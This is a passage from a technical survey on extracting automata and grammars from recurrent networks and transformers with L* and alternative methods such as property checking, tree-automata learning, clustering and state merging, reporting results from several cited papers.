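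A teacher that relies on the network's state vectors has no such guarantee, and without precautions it can accept almost any hypothesis. Weiss and colleagues normally take two precautions. The first time their teacher has to divide the state vectors, it does so along ten dimensions at once, which gives up to 1,024 regions. It also tries 100 random strings of up to ten symbols before accepting a hypothesis.

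To test how much this matters, they repeated the extractions from their 180 networks trained on small random DFAs. This time the first split used only one dimension, and the teacher tried no random strings. In 11 of the 18 groups of ten networks, it accepted the first hypothesis every time. The averages for some of the groups were:

| Network | States in the target's DFA | With precautions | Without precautions |
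|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, size 500, three letters | 5 | 5.0 states, 100% | 2.1 states, 64% |
| GRU, size 500, five letters | 5 | 4.9 states, 100% | 1.8 states, 74% |
| LSTM, size 500, three letters | 10 | 10.0 states, 100% | 1.7 states, 55% |
| GRU, size 500, three letters | 10 | 10.0 states, 100% | 2.5 states, 59% |
| LSTM, size 50, three letters | 10 | 67.8 states, 92% | 15.8 states, 66% |

The percentages measure agreement with the network on strings of length 10. Across all 18 groups, agreement without precautions ranged from 55% to 74%. Only the LSTMs in the last row averaged more than 2.5 states.

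The teacher stops so early because it follows all letters from the first vector it finds in each region and none from later ones. With two regions and three letters, it therefore checks at most seven strings, none longer than two symbols. A DFA with one or two states can easily be right on all of them. Weiss and colleagues explain that at this stage both the hypothesis and the teacher's regions reflect only very short strings, so differences between the two have not yet had a chance to appear.

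An extracted DFA can score perfectly on a validation set and still be wrong on other strings. *Testing-based Black-box Extraction of Simple Models from RNNs and Transformers* (Muškardin, Tappler and Aichernig, 2023) describes a network in the TAYSIR competition for which they extracted an eight-state DFA with 100% accuracy. With a stronger teacher, they could also extract a ten-state DFA. By the lower bound, the network's language needs at least ten states, so the eight-state DFA must be wrong on at least one string.

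On another network, they found an 18-state DFA with a reported error rate of 0.0002%. A stronger teacher found many counterexamples, and the hypotheses became much larger. They suspect that the training language was regular but that the network failed to generalise to all strings. So on the same network, L* can end with a small, accurate DFA or keep producing larger hypotheses, depending only on the teacher.

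### Does a large automaton mean a complex network?

Weiss and colleagues argue in their original paper that all the complexity of an extracted DFA comes from the network. L* proposes only the smallest DFAs that fit its answers, and every counterexample is genuine, so concrete inputs justify each state. When a method divides the state vectors in advance, a poor division can create states that the network's language does not need.

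If a hypothesis has 134 states, no smaller DFA can reproduce all the answers in the table, so one cannot dismiss the extra states as a fault of L*.

An extracted DFA can have many states even when little of the network's behaviour is complicated, because a single error can add a hundred states. In the extended version of their paper, Weiss and colleagues still say that a very large DFA is not necessarily incorrect, but they list L*'s intolerance to noise as a limitation. They want future methods to recognise and overcome noise in a network's behaviour.

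A simple rule can also require a large DFA. A network can track open brackets with two units, but a DFA needs another state for each level of nesting. The lower bound measures how hard it is to describe the network as a finite automaton, and another kind of description may be much shorter.

The extra states make the DFA harder to use as a summary of how the network treats typical strings, but they are useful in a search for errors. To judge their effect, one can compare an earlier, smaller hypothesis with the last one on a sample of relevant strings. If a 20-state and a 200-state DFA differ on only 0.1% of the sample, the additional 180 states have little effect on strings of that kind.

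An error on `25.net` looks irrelevant in a random sample, because only about one in three billion random six-symbol strings over the email alphabet is `25.net`. But a user could easily type it, and a program that relies on the network to check addresses would accept it.

### Can a program decide whether the automaton is correct?

In *Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks*, Marzouk and de la Higuera prove that no algorithm can always decide whether an idealised recurrent network and a probabilistic DFA give every string the same probability. The networks in the proof have one hidden layer, ReLU activation and rational weights, and compute with exact numbers. A probabilistic DFA is an automaton that assigns a probability to each next symbol and to the end of the string.

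The proof uses the halting problem, which no algorithm can solve: deciding for every Turing machine and input whether the machine ever stops. Marzouk and de la Higuera build a network that simulates the machine while reading a string of a's, one symbol at a time. Its halting unit stays at 0 until the machine stops and then becomes 1. While the unit is at 0, the network gives probability 1/2 to another a and 1/2 to the end of the string. When the unit becomes 1, these probabilities change to 2/3 and 1/3.

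A one-state automaton that always uses 1/2 and 1/2 is therefore equivalent to the network if and only if the machine never stops, so a program that could always decide equivalence would solve the halting problem. *Recurrent Neural Networks as Weighted Language Recognizers* (2017) uses a similar construction to prove that no algorithm can decide whether two such networks are equivalent. But an algorithm can decide whether two deterministic weighted automata are equivalent, in time proportional to the size of the alphabet times the cube of the total number of states.

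These proofs require exact values in the state vector. *On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines* (2020), Marzouk's master's thesis, assumes weights of finite precision, but the simulated machine stores its data as the digits of a fraction, and the number of digits it needs may keep growing. A real computer has only finitely many state vectors, so equivalence is decidable there in principle.

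Limiting string length makes the problem decidable but still hard. Marzouk and de la Higuera prove that comparing the two models on all strings of up to m symbols is EXP-hard, which means some cases take exponential time. They encode m in binary, so the time is exponential in the number of digits of m. With a one-letter alphabet and m equal to one million, a program can do the comparison by reading a million symbols, but with two letters, m = 100 already gives more than 10^30 strings.

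Approximate comparison is possible if the network is consistent, meaning that the probabilities of all strings add up to 1. To check whether the network and a consistent automaton differ by more than c on any single string, a program can compare them string by string until each model has assigned the listed strings a total probability of at least 1 − c. Every remaining string then has probability at most c in both models, so the two cannot differ by more than c on it. The original paper states that exact equivalence is undecidable for general networks, and Marzouk and de la Higuera (2021), in *Recurrent Neural Language Models and Weighted Automata*, state that it is also undecidable for consistent ones.

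L* needs "accept" or "reject" answers, not probabilities. The 2020 paper considers the cut-point language, the set of all strings with probability at least c, and leaves open whether a program can decide if it equals the language of a given DFA. For general networks, the paper's own results seem to rule this out. They include a proof that no program can always decide whether the cut-point language is empty, which is the same as deciding whether it equals the language of a DFA that rejects every string.

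The cut-point language of a consistent network is always finite, and therefore regular, because at most 1/c strings can have a probability at or above the threshold c. The language model trained on aⁿbⁿ can accept infinitely many strings because it used a different rule, which compares each symbol's probability with the threshold.

The halting construction also works for a network that accepts or rejects directly. Here the network accepts a string of a's if and only if the halting unit is 1 after the last symbol. If the machine never stops, the network accepts nothing. If the machine stops after T steps and the unit then stays at 1, the network accepts every string of at least T a's. The language is regular in both cases, so L* with a perfect teacher would finish. But no program can be a perfect teacher for all these networks, because it would have to decide whether the DFA that rejects everything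 is correct.

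## What can be extracted instead when L* does not finish?

One can learn a richer kind of machine than a DFA or ask a narrower question about the network. Both approaches can still run forever, though on fewer networks. Other methods always stop but do not guarantee that the automaton fits the network.

### Grammars for nested strings

Balanced brackets keep L* running because a DFA needs another state for every level of nesting. A visibly pushdown grammar can describe such languages with a few rules. "Visibly pushdown" means that each symbol always has the same effect on a stack. An opening bracket adds an item, a closing bracket removes one, and a letter leaves the stack unchanged, so the string alone determines which brackets match.

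*Extracting Context-Free Grammars from Recurrent Neural Networks using Tree-Automata Learning* (Barbot, Bollig and colleagues, 2021) turns each balanced string into a tree and runs a version of L* that learns tree automata. Each opening bracket becomes a node with two branches. The left branch holds the contents of the pair, and the right branch starts with the matching closing bracket and continues with whatever follows it. A leaf, written □, stands for the empty string.

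A tree automaton works from the leaves to the root and gives each node a state that depends on its symbol and the states below it. For balanced brackets, two states are enough:

| Part of the tree | State |
|---|---|
| □ | B, a balanced string |
| `)` above a B | C, a closing bracket followed by a balanced string |
| `(` with a B on the left and a C on the right | B |

The automaton accepts a tree if the root is in state B. The shape of the tree already records the nesting, so the automaton does not have to count. The equivalent grammar is S → ε and S → (S)S. For three types of bracket, the tree automaton needs only four states at any depth, whereas a DFA needs about 40 for depth 3 alone.

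The rows of the observation table are now trees, and its columns are larger trees with a gap. To fill a cell, the learner puts the row's tree into the column's gap, reads the combined tree back as a string and runs the network on it. If the combined tree does not have the shape of a balanced string's tree, the learner enters 0 without running the network. To find counterexamples, Barbot and colleagues combine random sampling with an A\* search of the network's state vectors. They report good preliminary results on recurrent networks from earlier work.

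This method learns the tree automaton directly, whereas Yellin and Weiss infer a grammar from a series of DFAs. The user has to specify which symbols open and close a pair. If these are unknown, *V-Star* (Jia and Tan, 2024) gives a way to infer the nesting from sample inputs.

With a perfect teacher, the tree version of L* stops only if there are finitely many classes of trees, so, like the original, it may never finish. Muškardin and Burgstaller (2025) point out in *Passive Model Learning of Visibly Deterministic Context-free Grammars* that palindromes are outside the new class. Strings of n a's, a b and n more a's are also outside it, because the letter a would have to add to the stack in the first half and remove from it in the second.

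If a network trained on brackets accepts them only up to depth 11, the tree automaton has to track depth after all. If the network misclassifies scattered balanced strings, each error can also add new classes, as it can for a DFA.

### Strings that the grammar cannot describe

Barbot and colleagues' learner never asks the network about unbalanced strings. If the network accepts `())`, the grammar will not show it.

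In November 2026, da Silva and Yovine addressed this problem in *Learning of Tree Automata applied to Neural Language Acceptors*. They also replaced the search through state vectors with tests on random trees, so their version works on transformers too.

They first added a detector to the original learner. Whenever the learner would enter 0 for an unbalanced string, the detector runs the network on that string and records the answer, but leaves the table unchanged. If the network accepts even one unbalanced string, no grammar of this kind can describe its whole language. Finding none is weaker evidence, because the detector tests only the strings that the learner queries.

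Their second version enters the network's real answers in the table. The arrows show how the results changed from the original learner to this version:

| Source of the answers | States | Membership queries | Unbalanced strings accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 nested languages | no change | no change | 0 of 24,228 |
| a program that accepts every string | 2 → 21 | 1,117 → 45,051 | 684 of 684 → 33,478 of 33,478 |
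| balanced brackets, with or without an extra `)` in front | 2 → 12 | 1,209 → 13,491 | 134 of 708 → 1,777 of 8,576 |
| a transformer trained on balanced brackets | 2 → 53 | 136 → 13,594 | 33 of 78 → 9,535 of 12,001 |

For the transformer, the original learner produced two states and exactly the grammar of balanced brackets. But the transformer also accepted about four in five of the unbalanced strings in the longer run, some with too many opening brackets and others with too many closing ones. The two-rule grammar correctly described the sampled balanced strings but did not reveal these errors.

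A richer class is not always an advantage. For the program that accepts every string, a DFA needs only one state and L* would finish at once, but the tree learner reached 21 states because several trees can represent the same string. To avoid recording an answer twice, the learner accepts only the standard tree for a balanced string and enters 0 for all the others.

This rule can even prevent termination, although Da Silva and Yovine write that their learner stops if some tree automaton accepts a set of trees whose strings make up the network's language. The program that accepts everything meets this condition, because an automaton can accept every tree, but that does not guarantee that the learner stops. In some trees, each bracket hangs directly below the previous one, always on the right. If such a tree has n opening brackets followed by m closing ones, the learner enters 1 when n and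 m differ, and 0 when they are equal and at least 2. No finite tree automaton can make that comparison for all n and m. The run ended only because the random trees revealed no further error.

The test on the transformer was even looser, allowing an error rate of 5% compared with 0.5% for the other runs, because each query took longer. The 53 states are therefore another provisional result, not a complete description of the transformer.

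### Checking one property

Often the user only needs to know whether the network obeys a certain rule. *On-the-fly Black-Box Probably Approximately Correct Checking of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Mayr, Visca and Yovine, 2020) uses Bounded-L* to learn only the violations, which are the strings that the network accepts but the rule forbids. To answer a membership query, the teacher runs the network on the string, checks the string against the rule, and answers yes only if it is a violation. The rule can be a DFA, a grammar, a short program or another network, as long as it classifies every string.

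There are two possible outcomes:

- **The learner finds a violation.** The network certainly breaks the rule, and the string proves it. This holds even if the run reaches a limit and the automaton is wrong about other strings.
- **The hypothesis is empty and passes the random test.** The network probably breaks the rule on at most a fraction ε of strings from the tested distribution. There may still be violations.

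If an empty hypothesis fails the test, the counterexample is a violation. A user who only wants to know whether violations exist can stop there. Continuing the run gives an automaton that describes the violations in general, which may help explain them.

The set of violations need not be regular, so the method still needs limits. Suppose a network accepts exactly the balanced brackets, and the rule forbids nesting deeper than one level. The violations are all the balanced strings with deeper nesting, and L* would run forever on them. The set can be non-regular even if the network's language is regular. If the network accepts everything and the rule requires balanced brackets, the violations are all the unbalanced strings.

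But if the network obeys the rule, the set of violations is empty, however complicated the network's language is. L*'s first hypothesis, a one-state DFA that rejects everything, is then correct. This is why a check can finish in under a second on a network whose full extraction never ends.

Mayr, Yovine and Visca (2021), in *Property Checking with Interpretable Error Characterization for Recurrent Neural Networks*, compare the two approaches:

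| Network | Extracting the whole language | Checking one rule |
|---|---|---|
| cruise control | 8 of 15 runs timed out after 200 seconds, 7 exceeded the state limit | no violation, every run under 0.7 seconds |
| DNA classifier | every run timed out | no violation, 5 seconds to 15 minutes |
| online shop | finished in 7 to 62 seconds | first violation after 0.7 to 3.9 seconds on average |

The cruise control rule is that the driver can brake only after accelerating, and must accelerate again before braking a second time. Five of the seven extracted DFAs accepted sequences that broke this rule, but the network rejected all of those sequences. The researchers then generated two million more sequences for each of these DFAs and found no rule-breaking sequence that both the DFA and the network accepted. Anyone who had checked the unfinished DFAs instead of the network would have wrongly concluded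 that the network broke the rule.

The rule for the online shop is that customers cannot make a purchase when their cart is empty. The researchers had deliberately put violations in the training data, and the method found them. Describing the violations in full took 102 to 191 seconds on average, longer than extracting the whole network.

A check can also reveal errors that a test set misses. One network that classified system logs accepted none of the abnormal logs in a test set of 33,600. The check still found logs that the network accepted even though they contained message types absent from all normal training logs. On average, it found the first such log within about six seconds.

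When a check finds no violations, the strength of that evidence depends on which random strings were tested. The DNA classifier was supposed to accept a sequence only if a certain stretch of six letters contained more A's and T's than C's and G's. The teacher tested random sequences of 50 letters, about two thirds of which don't meet this condition. But if the network accepts hardly any random DNA, the check will find no violations whether or not the network has learned the rule. It would help to report how many of the tested strings the network accepted.

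Rare violations also take time to find. Mayr and colleagues trained a network to 99.6% accuracy on strings with two types of bracket and checked whether every string it accepted was balanced. Some runs reached a 300-second limit, and not every run found a violation.

The same method can compare two networks by treating every string on which they disagree as a violation. Mayr and colleagues trained one network on Tomita 5 and another on a subset of that language. Both networks passed a check that they accepted only strings in Tomita 5, but the comparison showed they were not equivalent. One difference was that the second network rejected the empty string.

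### Methods with a built-in end

Clustering groups the network's state vectors and makes each group a state of the automaton. It always finishes because the user chooses the number of groups, but it works well only if vectors in the same group lead to the same future behaviour. Dave and colleagues found clustering more stable than L* on partially trained networks. However, a small automaton may match the target language more closely than it matches the network's behaviour.

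Another approach is to learn from a fixed set of traces, which are records of the network's inputs, state vectors and answers. The program builds a tree with one path per trace and then merges similar states. Each merge removes a state, so the program must stop.

Slimi, Le Gall and Lemesle (2025), in *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks*, extend this idea to networks that read real numbers instead of letters. In a lattice automaton, a transition can cover a range of inputs, such as all numbers from 0 to 10. The program merges two states if the network gives the same answer in both and the angle between their typical state vectors is within a small threshold chosen by the user.

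The resulting automaton accepts every trace that the network accepted, but it may also accept strings that the network rejects. If there are too few traces, it may reject strings that the network accepts. In the corrected results, which cover the seven Tomita languages and seven versions with real numbers, the automata had one to four states and agreed with the networks on all test strings. All of these languages are regular, and the networks had learned them almost perfectly, so the results do not show how well the method would work where L* fails.

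With balanced brackets, for example, if the program merges the states for three and four open brackets, the automaton wrongly accepts four opening brackets followed by three closing ones. If the program merges no counts, the automaton is correct only up to the greatest depth in the traces. In either case, the program stops without warning the user of the error.

A fixed data set can also be used to learn models from a richer class than DFAs. Muškardin and Burgstaller learn visibly pushdown automata from labelled strings. They discard the unbalanced strings and mark each closing symbol with the opening symbol it matches. An ordinary state-merging program for DFAs can then learn from the resulting strings. The program needs more data because the marking enlarges the alphabet. With three types of bracket, for example, there are 12 symbols instead of six.

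Muškardin and Burgstaller tested this method on 13 nested languages with about 5,000 training strings each. For seven languages, the result classified every test string correctly. F1 measures accuracy on accepted strings from 0 to 1. On one language, the ordinary program produced 246 states and an F1 score of 0.60, while theirs needed one state and scored 1. Their lowest score was 0.60, for a language with only ten positive training strings. They suggest using the method on recurrent networks but have not tested it on any. The method discards unbalanced strings, so it would miss the errors that da Silva and Yovine found in the transformer.

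### A variant of L* with a fixed sample

*Automata Learning and Identification of the Support of Language Models* (Bhattamishra, Hahn and Kanade, 2026) keeps L*'s table but replaces the equivalence query with a check against a fixed sample. The language model generates the sample and labels each prefix with the symbols that may come next and whether the string may end there. Symbols with a probability below a cutoff are ruled out. The learner stops once its DFA reproduces every label in the sample.

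The extra labels are useful because a language model generates almost no negative examples. On a language with two types of bracket nested up to two deep, the new learner found the correct eight-state DFA from about ten strings. Ordinary L*, which uses only yes-or-no labels, did not find it from 1,000 strings.

The learner may never stop, even with a fixed sample. Suppose a label marks a symbol as one that cannot come next in any string of the language, but the hypothesis allows it. The learner looks for a string that the hypothesis wrongly accepts, adds a state and tries again. If the language is not regular, there may always be another such string. Bhattamishra and colleagues prove that the learner terminates only for regular languages.

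They also report runs that did not finish. Some poorly trained transformers needed thousands of states, and the learner was still running after a day. In another experiment, they prompted a large language model to generate two types of bracket nested up to four deep. The learner passed 1,000 states without fitting a sample of 100 strings. An intermediate DFA with about 384 states got every label right on only 64% of new strings.

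On easier tasks, DFAs extracted from the same kind of model had 3 to 128 states and got every label right on 94% to 100% of new strings. These percentages are for strings that the model tends to generate, so they are weak evidence of accuracy on other strings.

Even so, such a DFA can help find errors. Bhattamishra and colleagues trained a transformer on strings with an odd number of 1s, and all 1,000 strings they sampled from it were correct. The learner used these strings to build a DFA with 26 states, although the target language needs only two. From the differences between the two DFAs, the researchers listed 1,000 strings that the transformer was likely to get wrong, and it got 987 of them wrong.

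### How to choose

If the user has a particular rule in mind, a property check is the best place to start, because it is often fast and any violation it finds is real. But the random strings need to include plausible violations. For the rule that every email address contains an @, uniformly random strings would probably miss errors such as `25.net`. Real addresses with the @ removed would be a much better test.

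Extracting a grammar is worth trying if the counterexamples from L* nest ever more deeply in a consistent pattern. A sensible first step is to check that the network accepts only balanced strings. For the transformer above, this check would have revealed the problem before anyone extracted the two-rule grammar. If the counterexamples have no common pattern, as with the email network, a grammar is unlikely to help.

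Clustering and state merging suit users who need a small automaton for typical strings and can tolerate errors on others. The last hypothesis from the unfinished L* run is also a candidate, so it makes sense to compare all the candidates with the network on the same new sample. If two are equally accurate, the smaller one is easier to read.
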